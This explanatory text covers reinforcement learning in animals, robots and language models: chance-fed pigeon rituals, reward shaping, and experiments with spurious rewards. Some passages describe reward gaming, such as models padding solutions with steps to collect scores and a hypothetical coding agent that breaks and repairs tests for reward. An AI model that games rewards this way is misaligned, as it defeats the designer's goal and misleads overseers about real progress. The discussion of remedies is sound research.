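Suppose a learner has a fixed list of responses, whose probabilities add up to 1. Each time food comes, the learner is making one of them. If that response is *a*, which has probability p, then p rises by α(1 − p), where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The other probabilities fall to (1 − α) times their previous values.

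The food ignores behavior, so it arrives during *a* with probability p, and *a* gains α(1 − p). With probability 1 − p it arrives during some other response, and *a* loses αp. The expected change in p is

p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0

The update rule for a simple artificial learner, α × p(a) × (r(a) − r̄), gives the same result. Every response gets the same food, so r(a) equals the average reward r̄ and the average update is zero.

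Each feeding still changes the probabilities, even though the average change is zero. The quantity p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and falls to zero when *a* either is certain or never occurs. Each feeding multiplies the expected value of this quantity by 1 − α². The expected value therefore shrinks toward zero for every response on the list, and the learner ends up making one response all the time.

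The speed of this process depends heavily on the step size, α. If α is 0.1, the expected value of p(1 − p) halves about every 69 feedings, which is less than two of Timberlake and Lucas's daily sessions. If α is 0.01, it takes about 6,900 feedings, or more than 170 sessions. Chance pairing can produce rituals as quickly as Skinner saw them only if a single feeding has a large effect.

Since the expected change in p is always zero, the average value of p across many learners stays at its starting value. Each learner ends with p at either 1 or 0, so the share of learners that settle on *a* equals the probability *a* had at the start.

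Suppose three responses start with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and α is 0.1. If the first meal happens to come during the rarest response, the probabilities become 0.63, 0.18 and 0.19, which nearly doubles the probability of that response. If it comes during the most common one, they become 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. Out of 1,000 such learners, about 700 would settle on the first response, 200 on the second and 100 on the third.

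The ritual would look completely arbitrary to someone who watched only one of the last hundred birds, because the food never depended on it and the same bird could easily have developed a different one. Someone who watched all 1,000 would see a habit typical of the species, with some exceptions. How common each ritual is depends on the birds' prior repertoire, and the one a particular bird develops is a matter of chance.

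With these starting values, two learners end up with the same ritual 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), compared with 10% if they start with ten equally likely responses. How much birds differ therefore mostly reflects what they were likely to do at the start. Skinner came close to this point when he wrote that a 15-second timer in effect rewards the limited set of things a pigeon tends to do 15 seconds after eating. The calculation is also relevant to language models trained with random rewards, if each reward strengthens whatever the model has just produced. A learner that responds only to the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expects would form no ritual here, because it would soon come to expect the timed food.

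Neuringer's pigeons fit the model reasonably well. With a large step size of 0.3, three earned rewards raise the probability of a response from 0.1 to about 0.69. Free food would then leave about 69% of birds pecking permanently.

The model does not fit the results from the pretrained pigeons. If training had raised the probability of pecking or turning to 0.8, each bird would have had a one in five chance of losing the trained act, and the chance of all four losing it would have been less than two in a thousand. The model fits Staddon and Simmelhag's birds even worse. If wall pecking had started at a probability of 0.05, the chance that all four would settle on it is about six in a million. Bird 49 had not pecked at all in its earlier sessions, and in the model a response with a probability of zero stays at zero.

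The model also cannot explain why birds went to the feeder wall when this canceled their food, because under its rule a response that food never follows can only become rarer. It does not track the time since the last meal, so it predicts that the dominant response will fill the whole interval, but pigeons did one thing after eating and another before the next meal. It also conflicts with the behavior of Skinner's own bird, because a learner in the model that has settled on hopping can never start walking. The 17 students who formed no persistent superstition could be made to fit by counting sitting still as a response they had settled on, but a model this flexible would fit almost any result.

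In most of these failures, behavior moved in a direction that the food did not push it. A built-in tendency to approach the feeder wall could explain this, like the tendency to peck that Dayan and colleagues gave their simulated pigeon. The expected change in behavior would then not be zero, and birds with different habits could all move toward the same behavior, as the four pretrained pigeons did.

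## Shaping rewards in artificial learners

Engineers who train robots with reward face the same problem Skinner's group had with the pigeon that would not bowl. A robot that starts with random movements may never complete its task and so never earn the reward. In the 1990s, several researchers borrowed the animal trainer's solution. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, who called their method robot shaping, wrote a second program to act as the trainer. The program monitored a small mobile robot and rewarded it step by step, for example when it moved toward a light.

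Lisa Saksida, Scott Raymond and David Touretzky stayed closer to animal training. Their robot began with a built-in behavior, which was a sequence of actions, each with a condition for starting it. They gradually modified this behavior with well-timed rewards, and trained the robot to do several different tasks from the same starting behavior.

Machine learning researchers now mostly use "shaping" to mean adding a bonus for progress to the reward for finishing the task. An important difference from Skinner's shaping is that a programmer usually writes the bonus once and leaves it in place, whereas an animal trainer stops rewarding an early approximation once the animal can do better. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* describes an exception, a bonus that changes with the learner's early experience, and reports a test of it on a simulated two-legged walker.

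### The bicycle that rode in circles

The Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) described a program that learned to balance a simulated bicycle. At each moment, the program received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast each was changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven meters. Across 40 learners, it took an average of about 500 falls to master balancing.

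Learning to balance a bicycle needed no shaping because a beginner falls often and so gets plenty of feedback. But a beginner almost never reaches a distant goal, so Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded the program for making progress toward it. At first they did not penalize the program for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles because it collected reward while heading toward the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

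The program rode in circles because its reward was a faulty proxy, not because of instinctive drift. It had learned the contingency correctly and was earning more reward than it would have by riding to the goal, whereas the Brelands' pigs lost food by rooting. The circling can be explained without any tendency from before training.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

The obvious repair is to charge the program for riding away as much as it earns for riding closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a general version of this repair is safe. The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising that state seems. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

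F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in meters. A bicycle travels a lap through three points, A, B and C, which are 100, 80 and 90 meters from the goal.

| Part of the lap | Potential-based bonus | Reward for progress only |
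|---|---|---|
| A to B, 20 meters closer | −80 + 100 = +20 | +20 |
| B to C, 10 meters farther away | −90 + 80 = −10 | 0 |
| C to A, 10 meters farther away | −100 + 90 = −10 | 0 |
| Whole lap | 0 | +20 |

Riding straight from A to the goal earns a bonus of 100 under either rule. If only progress counts, five laps also earn 100 and a sixth earns more, so the program does better by circling unless the reward for arriving is large enough to compensate. Under the potential-based rule, circling earns no net bonus, however many laps the program makes.

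The cancellation works for any route because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over a ride of *n* steps from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a ride can end, every completed ride from the same starting point receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀). Because this adds the same amount to every policy's total, it can't change which policy is best. When γ is below 1, the bonuses for a single lap may not sum exactly to zero, but later bonuses make up the difference. If a ride never ends, the total is still −Φ(s₀), because γⁿ shrinks toward zero.

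Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than a potential-based bonus or a rescaling of the whole reward can make the wrong policy best in some task. A designer who knows a particular task well may still find another bonus that does no harm there, but has no general guarantee. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

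By this standard, the dog trainer's reward for turning toward the cupboard is unsafe, because in principle the dog could keep earning food by turning back and forth. The trainer prevents this by soon ceasing to reward turns. When the reward is fixed and nobody is watching, the bonus has to be designed to prevent this loop.

A bonus can also change the best policy without creating a loop. In *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) analyze an agent that has a fixed amount of time to meet a moving target. If only the agent's effort and its final distance from the target count, the best path is a straight line toward the place where the target will be. If the agent is also penalized at every moment for being far from the target, the best path can be to chase it. Vastola and Rajan were not studying shaping, but a designer might easily add such a penalty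 as a hint. The penalty changes the task, but a potential-based bonus for getting nearer to the target would not.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is about which policy is best. It does not guarantee that a particular learner will find that policy or that the bonus will help.

A safe bonus can still leave a program stuck, like Köhler's dogs, which ran straight at food behind a fence. Suppose a program controls a simulated dog two meters from the food, with the fence in between, and the way around first leads to a point five meters from the food. The potential is again minus the distance, and γ is 1. Walking around the fence loses three points of bonus before it gains five. Every path to the food earns the same total bonus, two points, so a program that compares whole routes takes the way around, the only one open. A program that looks only one step ahead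 stays at the fence, because each step away from the food loses points. Without the bonus, that program might have wandered at random and found the way around.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains more exactly what a potential-based bonus does to a learner. Many programs keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward they can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step they compare this estimate with the reward *r* they received plus the best estimate for the next state, and correct it by a fraction of the difference. With the bonus, the difference is

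r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Now take a second learner that gets no bonus but starts with each estimate higher by Φ(s). Its difference is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

which is the same quantity with the terms in another order. Given the same experience, both learners therefore make the same corrections throughout training. They also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of those estimates doesn't affect the comparison.

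A potential-based bonus has the same effect on these learners as different starting expectations, so it gives them a prior repertoire. This speeds up learning when the expectations are good, but the learner has to unlearn bad ones.

Experience can correct expectations of this kind, but Dayan and colleagues gave their simulated pigeon a built-in push toward pecking that continued no matter how well the bird had learned that pecking lost it food. The theorem therefore does not protect against instinctive drift. It compares policies by how much reward they earn, and an animal that drifts is already following a policy that earns less reward than the animal could get.

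In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested how much potential-based bonuses help in practice by comparing them with ordinary bonuses for a humanoid robot. The potential-based bonuses sped up learning only slightly. Their main advantage was that the results depended less on the bonus size the designer chose. This matters because a badly tuned ordinary bonus can produce erratic movement.

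### Choosing the reward for the learner

Potential-based shaping still treats the task's own reward as a statement of the goal and adds a hint to it. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto went further in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) and treated the whole reward as an instrument. They separated the designer's measure of success from the reward that the learner receives, and asked which reward leads this learner to do best by the designer's measure. Researchers call this the optimal reward problem. In symbols, the designer looks for

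R* = arg max over R of E[ F(h) | learner A trained with reward R ]

Here *h* is everything that happens over the learner's lifetime, and F(h) is the designer's score for it. E is the average over chance events and the environments the learner might face. To apply the formula, the designer tries each available reward R on learner A and keeps the one with the highest average score.

If the learner always found the best policy for whatever reward it got, no reward would serve the designer better than the score itself. A different reward can work better only because the learner is limited in some way, such as having too little time to learn.

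In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal living in a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The animal could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the designer's score counted only the time it spent not hungry. They searched over rewards that depended on both hunger and thirst. The best reward took thirst into account, although the score did not, and it produced higher scores than rewarding the animal only for not being hungry.

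An inexperienced animal in this world can easily reach the food while thirsty, try to eat, and get nothing. If it is rewarded for not being thirsty, it learns to drink long before it discovers that drinking makes eating possible. If this reward is too large, the animal would stay beside the water. The search handles this automatically, because a reward that keeps the animal there gets a low score.

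Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis extended the idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) to agents with limited computing power. If an agent plans only a few moves ahead and the nearest food is farther away, it predicts no food from any of its plans and has no basis for choosing between them. A small reward for visiting places it hasn't been to recently gives it a reason to move. An agent that could plan all the way to the food would not need this reward, and might even be distracted by it.

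Sometimes the designer also can't use the true objective as a reward, because the learner can't measure it. In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) studied a program that has to predict many changing signals but can observe only one at a time. The designer wants a low average error over all the signals, but the program never sees this average. Linke and colleagues compared 14 substitute rewards and found that those based on the amount of learning worked well, such as rewarding the program when an observation changed its prediction a lot.

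This worked reliably only if each predictor slowed its learning when it could make no further progress. Suppose one signal is pure noise, typically 10 units away from its average, and a predictor always moves a tenth of the way toward the latest observation. Its prediction will keep jumping by about one unit per observation, so a program rewarded for changes in its predictions would keep watching the noise. If the predictor took smaller steps over time, its prediction would settle and the program would switch to other signals.

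Solving the optimal reward problem can take a lot of computation because the designer must train many learners to compare rewards. A reward that suits one learner may also fail with another. Animal trainers do something similar by eye when they adjust the training steps for a nervous dog, but they can test those steps only on that dog.

### Reward as a message

The theorem and the optimal reward problem both assume that the designer knows how the learner will use the reward. People without training in machine learning may expect the learner to use it differently. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), tested this with a virtual dog that had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden, on a grid of nine tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people watched single moves by different dogs and responded to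 each with anything from a mild shock to a few treats.

Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that let a dog gain net reward by repeating at least one loop, which they should have avoided if they thought of reward as an incentive. On average, a dog that followed the path for three steps and then returned to the start through the garden earned 1.2 points per lap, on a scale where a treat was worth one point. Most people seemed to recognize that such a net gain would appeal to a dog. For example, 32 of the 39 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and three praises than nothing.

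Ho and colleagues concluded that people use reward as a message meaning "that was correct". A learner that understands the message can combine the correct moves into a complete route. A learner that maximizes reward does something else. Suppose that praise is worth 0.5 and the treat for entering the house is worth 1, that stepping backward earns nothing, and that γ is 0.9. A dog on the last tile before the house can enter and earn 1. Or it can step back and forward again forever, which is worth

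(0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.4

so it never enters the house. A scolding worth −0.5 for each step back would remove this loop, because the discounted praise that follows is worth only 0.45.

The third set of experiments tested whether people would make such corrections when they saw the loops. In each of three studies, 180 people trained a virtual dog or child over ten game days. Some of the virtual learners maximized reward, while others treated the feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. One of the second kind considered 2,592 possible target behaviors and worked out which best explained the feedback so far.

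People taught all the learners to stay on the path, but they generally taught the whole task only to those that interpreted reward as a message. Learners that maximized reward tended to walk back and forth collecting praise, and their teachers did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps any more than other teachers did. Learners that were better at maximizing reward were often harder to train. The task was teachable, though, since simulated teachers that gave rewards mainly for entering the house succeeded with every type of learner.

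Some of these people may have been shaping in Skinner's sense. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 rewarded almost any step onto the path, whichever way the dog was heading. A trainer who meant to teach "stay on the path" first and "go to the house" later would do the same. But she would then have to stop rewarding the first behavior, and people were slow to do this. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which a dog performed the task perfectly for two days and then walked the six-step loop. Of 37 people, 24 gave it more reward than punishment for the loop.

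People might not fail in the same way with real dogs, which get tired and full and may not add up future rewards as the programs did. Most of Galbicka and colleagues' rats, for example, kept making long runs of lever presses even though this made food come more slowly. An animal that responds more to what has just earned food than to the total it could earn is less likely to exploit loops in a teacher's rewards. Ordinary teaching habits may therefore work reasonably well with animals but fail with programs that are better at maximizing reward.

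### Why training the parts first can help

Bonuses make reward more frequent, but a trainer can also do this by breaking up the task. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, worked out mathematically how much time this can save. Their learner has to master a task made of several component skills. It faces a series of *T* two-way choices, and it updates itself only if it gets all of them right. A beginner that guesses succeeds once in 2ᵀ attempts, which is once in 256 if T is 8. The time needed to learn a single component is then roughly proportional to

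2^(T−2) / (T − 2)

Raising T from 8 to 12 makes a component take almost ten times as long, mainly because the learner rarely succeeds at first.

In the full task, the learner must also discover how much weight to give each component. A mouse might have to respond mostly to a sound, for example, when it naturally attends to a light. With two components, let a₁ be the learner's initial weight on the first component times the correct weight, and a₂ the same product for the second. By the approximate formulas in the paper, a learner trained directly on the full task needs about

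1 / (a₁² + a₂²)

times as long as it would need to learn one component alone.

If the correct weights are equal and the learner starts with them, each product is 0.5 and direct training takes twice as long as training one component. Training the two components separately also takes twice as long, so shaping saves no time. Suppose instead that the correct weights are 0.10 and 0.99 but the learner starts with 0.99 and 0.15, so it attends almost entirely to the component that hardly matters. The products are then about 0.10 and 0.15, and direct training takes about 31 times as long as training one component. Training the components first still takes only twice as long, plus a shorter period for learning to combine them.

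In this model, shaping saves the most time when the task is hard and the learner initially attends to the wrong things. Training a neglected component separately works because the learner practices that component alone, however little attention it would have received in the full task. Shaping can thus overcome this kind of bias in the prior repertoire, if learning can change it.

Lee and colleagues also added random noise to the learner's updates. When the noise mostly affected how the learner weighted the components, training the components first often succeeded where direct training failed. When learning the components was very noisy, both methods failed.

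The theory covers only part of what trainers do. Its components are independent skills that the learner combines by weighting them, whereas a dog that fetches a towel performs its skills one after another. The theory also leaves out successive approximation to a single act, such as a puppy touching a cone from farther and farther away. It shows why all-or-nothing reward quickly becomes impractical as tasks get harder, and why two learners facing the same task may need very different amounts of shaping.

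### Intermediate rewards for language models

Developers who train language models to solve long problems face the same shortage of reward when they score only the final answer. One remedy is a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the solution.

Step scores can bring back the bicycle's problem, because if the total reward is the sum of the scores, a model can earn more by writing more steps. Three useful steps that score 0.9 each earn 2.7, while ten trivial steps with the same score earn 9, even if they never reach an answer. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues observed this kind of failure in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), where models learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps. One of their remedies was to reward the difference between neighboring steps' scores, so that most of the scores cancel when the rewards are added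 up. Ng and colleagues' bonuses cancel around a loop for much the same reason.

Jie Cheng and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in *Stop Summation* (2025), which blamed the problem on adding up step scores. They instead valued each point in a solution by the lowest step score from there on. Adding padding then doesn't raise the value, since ten steps that score 0.9 have the same minimum as three. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, without a process reward model, partly because it expected the model in training to exploit one.

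A written solution only gets longer and never returns to an earlier state, so these failures are shortcuts rather than true loops. A language model that acts as an agent can return to an earlier state. If a developer rewards a coding agent for every failing test it repairs but doesn't penalize it for breaking a passing test, the agent could break and repair the same test indefinitely. This is the same incentive as in the bicycle example. A potential equal to the number of passing tests would remove it, because each break would subtract as much reward as the next repair added.

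Whether a language model would discover such a loop also depends on what it already does before reward training begins. Pretrained models often restate a problem or repeat themselves, so reward can strengthen padding from the start of training. If an agent never breaks a working test, reward cannot strengthen that behavior, however much reward the loop would produce.

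## Experiments on how pretraining limits what reward teaches language models

Reward cannot strengthen behavior that a language model never produces, so pretraining limits both the useful behavior developers can teach and the shortcuts a model can learn. Two formulas give a rough measure of this limit.

### Two formulas

The first formula applies when developers penalize a model for moving away from its pretrained policy, which they often do to keep its writing sensible. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the pretrained model gives response *y*, π(y) the probability under the policy in training, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximize the average, over the model's own responses, of

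r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. If training works perfectly, it ends in a policy π* for which

π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Reward multiplies the probabilities from pretraining and does not replace them. For two responses *a* and *b*, this means that

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If *a* starts out 1,000 times rarer than *b*, it becomes more likely than *b* only if the last factor is greater than 1,000. Its reward must therefore exceed *b*'s by more than β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β.

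Suppose a model can give only two responses to a question. The right one gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, but the model is initially 1,000 times less likely to give the right one.

| Penalty (β) | Factor by which reward improves the odds | Final share of right responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 485 million | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |

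With the penalty coefficient β at 0.2, the model gives the wrong response 87% of the time, even with a correct reward and perfect training. The penalty works somewhat like the built-in push toward pecking in Dayan and colleagues' simulated pigeon, though an engineer adds the penalty on purpose and can reduce it.

Developers sometimes set β to zero, and the first formula then imposes no limit. The second formula still does. If a response has probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* samples is

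1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A response with a probability of 0.001 appears in a batch of 16 samples only 1.6% of the time.

Many of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which this matters a great deal. The model answers the same question several times, often 16, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

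The update makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. When one answer out of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, A is about 3.9 for the successful answer and −0.26 for each of the others. When all 16 earn 0, A is zero for every answer, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Training on many questions loosens the limit. An update that covers 128 questions with 16 answers each uses 2,048 answers, so a general habit with a probability of 0.001 per answer would appear about twice per update. A one-in-a-million habit would still appear only about once in 490 updates.

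Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model on single logic puzzles. It quickly learned both a puzzle it had solved in 5 of 16 attempts and one it had solved in only 1 of 16. It also got better at other puzzles of the same type, but not at different types. Wu and colleagues note that a model trained this way can't learn from a puzzle it never solves.

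The harm a faulty reward can do also depends on the starting frequency of the behavior it rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the scorer wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain expression. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the expression was "python" and stalled at 64.3% when it was the opening word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a clean scorer. The damage tracked the expression's initial frequency multiplied by the reward advantage it brought, the same two factors that appear in the update rule for a simple artificial learner.

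### Random rewards that raised test scores

When a coin toss decides the reward, the expected change in the model's behavior should be zero, as it was in the calculation for pigeons fed on a timer. Gupta and Joshi give a more general measure of how much a noisy reward can teach:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers that earn reward) − (share of right answers that don't)

For a scorer that tosses a coin, J is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Training can tolerate a lot of noise as long as J stays positive. In one experiment, the scorer reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when trained without the noise.

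Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless reported large gains at J = 0. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
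| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The same spurious rewards barely helped two other model families, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo2, and sometimes made them worse. OLMo2 improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less from spurious rewards on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The alternatives to correct rewards changed its score on that contest by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

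Part of the gain on MATH-500 may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. According to Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the work, critics put the starting score at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From that baseline, the coin toss would have added only 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also cite experiments by Oertell and others in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. Even a smaller gain would need explaining, since the coin toss contained no information about the answers.

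### The habit that spurious rewards strengthened

Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved problems. Before any reward training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it made up the output. About 61% of the answers with code were right, compared with 28% of those without. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. On average across the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

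They then tested whether the code itself mattered. Forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, answers could earn reward only if they did not mention Python. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for including an answer box then stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code was only one of several useful habits.

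A model's common method can also be a poor one. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers and got 21% of these right, compared with 40% of the few without code. Rewarding answers for containing a boxed result, or for being wrong, lowered its score. When Shao and colleagues gave these rewards only to answers without code, the score rose by 8.9 points with the box reward and 5.5 points with the wrong-answer reward.

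These experiments help explain why the same reward can improve one model and harm another, but not why a reward assigned by coin toss would favor a common habit. Researchers have proposed several explanations for that effect.

### Clipping

GRPO limits how far a single update can change the probability of a word. With a typical setting, it stops pushing a word's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times the old value. A word with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before it hits this cap, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Shao and colleagues proposed that this asymmetry, known as clipping bias, makes random rewards reinforce what the model already tends to do.

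To test this, they removed the cap in three ways. Random rewards then no longer raised the score reliably. But runs without the cap were very unstable, and some improved by chance. The revised abstract that Shao and colleagues published in February 2026 still gives clipping as the explanation.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model and training questions and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy could fall with the cap and often rose without it. The cap affected at most 0.2% of words. They calculated that the random part of the learning signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from the cap, and concluded that the cap could not be responsible for the gains in accuracy.

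The calculation is less decisive than it looks, because random noise partly cancels over time while a steady bias accumulates. If the effect of clipping always pointed the same way, it could match noise 17 times its size after about 290 updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The runs are better evidence, because accuracy often rose without clipping. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, though it may contribute to some.

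In the runs by Chen and colleagues, the model's answers became more uniform with clipping and more varied without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so greater uniformity alone does not explain the gains.

### Test questions seen in pretraining

The Qwen models may already have been trained on the test questions. Researchers test for this by giving a model the first part of a question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Spurious rewards might therefore be making the model recall solutions it had memorized.

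In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this recall by measuring perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. Both perplexities stayed high on LiveMathBench, a newer set of questions used as a control. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

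Yan and colleagues also copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. Activity from layers 18 to 20 restored much of the improvement, and scaling particular units there could raise or lower the score on contaminated questions. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This group could include questions the model had never seen but had learned to solve, so their evidence for memorization is weaker for individual questions than for the whole test.

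Leaked questions cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards have also helped on tests that apparently had not leaked. Wu and colleagues used a set of logic questions called Operation, and neither of their two models could complete any of the questions word for word. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on this set by 26.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 8.8 points, but lowered the Llama model's score on MATH-500 by 5.7 points.

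### Models that are already good at the task

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong at the task. Suppose that a model answers a question 16 times and gets *c* answers right. Before GRPO's rescaling, correct rewards would give the right answers a combined push of

c × (16 − c) / 16

A coin toss gives them no push on average, so the expected loss from using one is this entire amount, which is 4 if the model gets 8 answers right, 3 if it gets 12 right, and about 0.9 if it gets 15 right. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models lose less from random rewards and are therefore more likely to improve.

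Only the first part of this conclusion follows from the formula. A model that loses less from a coin toss still gains nothing from it on average, and the loss is just as small for a weak model that gets only 1 answer out of 16 right.

Their experiments fit the idea better. They gave random rewards to a Llama model already trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, and it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same test questions, did not improve as much. When they replaced the training questions with harder ones, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated but improved little.

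The results of Wu and colleagues show that a model's starting score is not a sufficient guide, however.

| Model and test | Score before training | After random rewards | After correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic (logic puzzles) | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
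| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B started higher on BBH than on Operation, but random rewards hurt it on BBH and helped it on Operation. Wu and colleagues prefer pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. This measure counts abilities that a model shows only occasionally. They trained both models on SynLogic puzzles before testing them on Operation, so some of the gain there may come from learning how to present an answer.

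Correct rewards beat random ones in every row of the table, so the model learns more from a reward that depends on the answer than from a random one.

### Identical rewards, different learners

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models trained on identical answers and rewards change in much the same way, as might be expected if random rewards only amplify what a model already does. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of the same OLMo-2 model. The earlier one came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one had been trained on another 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of selected, more task-focused text. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the earlier checkpoint scored 2.5% and the later one 13.5%.

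Mao and colleagues collected answers from each of the two checkpoints, assigned random rewards to them, and trained each checkpoint on both sets of answers. They repeated each combination 16 times.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that learned from them | Average gain, in points | Final score of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 4.5 | 80.0% |
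| Later | Earlier | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both collections. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, though, nearly all of the difference comes from the one run that reached 80%. That run gained 66.5 points, and the other 15 must have averaged only about 0.4. The comparison using the later checkpoint's answers is more convincing, because the average gain would still be well above 10 points without the best run.

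This experiment holds constant the number of right answers that earned reward by luck, so that number cannot explain why the checkpoints differed. Test questions memorized in pretraining are also unlikely to explain the difference, because the arithmetic problems were new. The two checkpoints must have changed differently in response to the same updates.

Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers in two OLMo checkpoints that both initially scored 3.5%. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. By the sampling formula, models with the same success rate should find a right answer about equally often, at least if their successes are spread similarly over the questions. A model's prior repertoire therefore affects both how often it succeeds and how much it can improve from each success.

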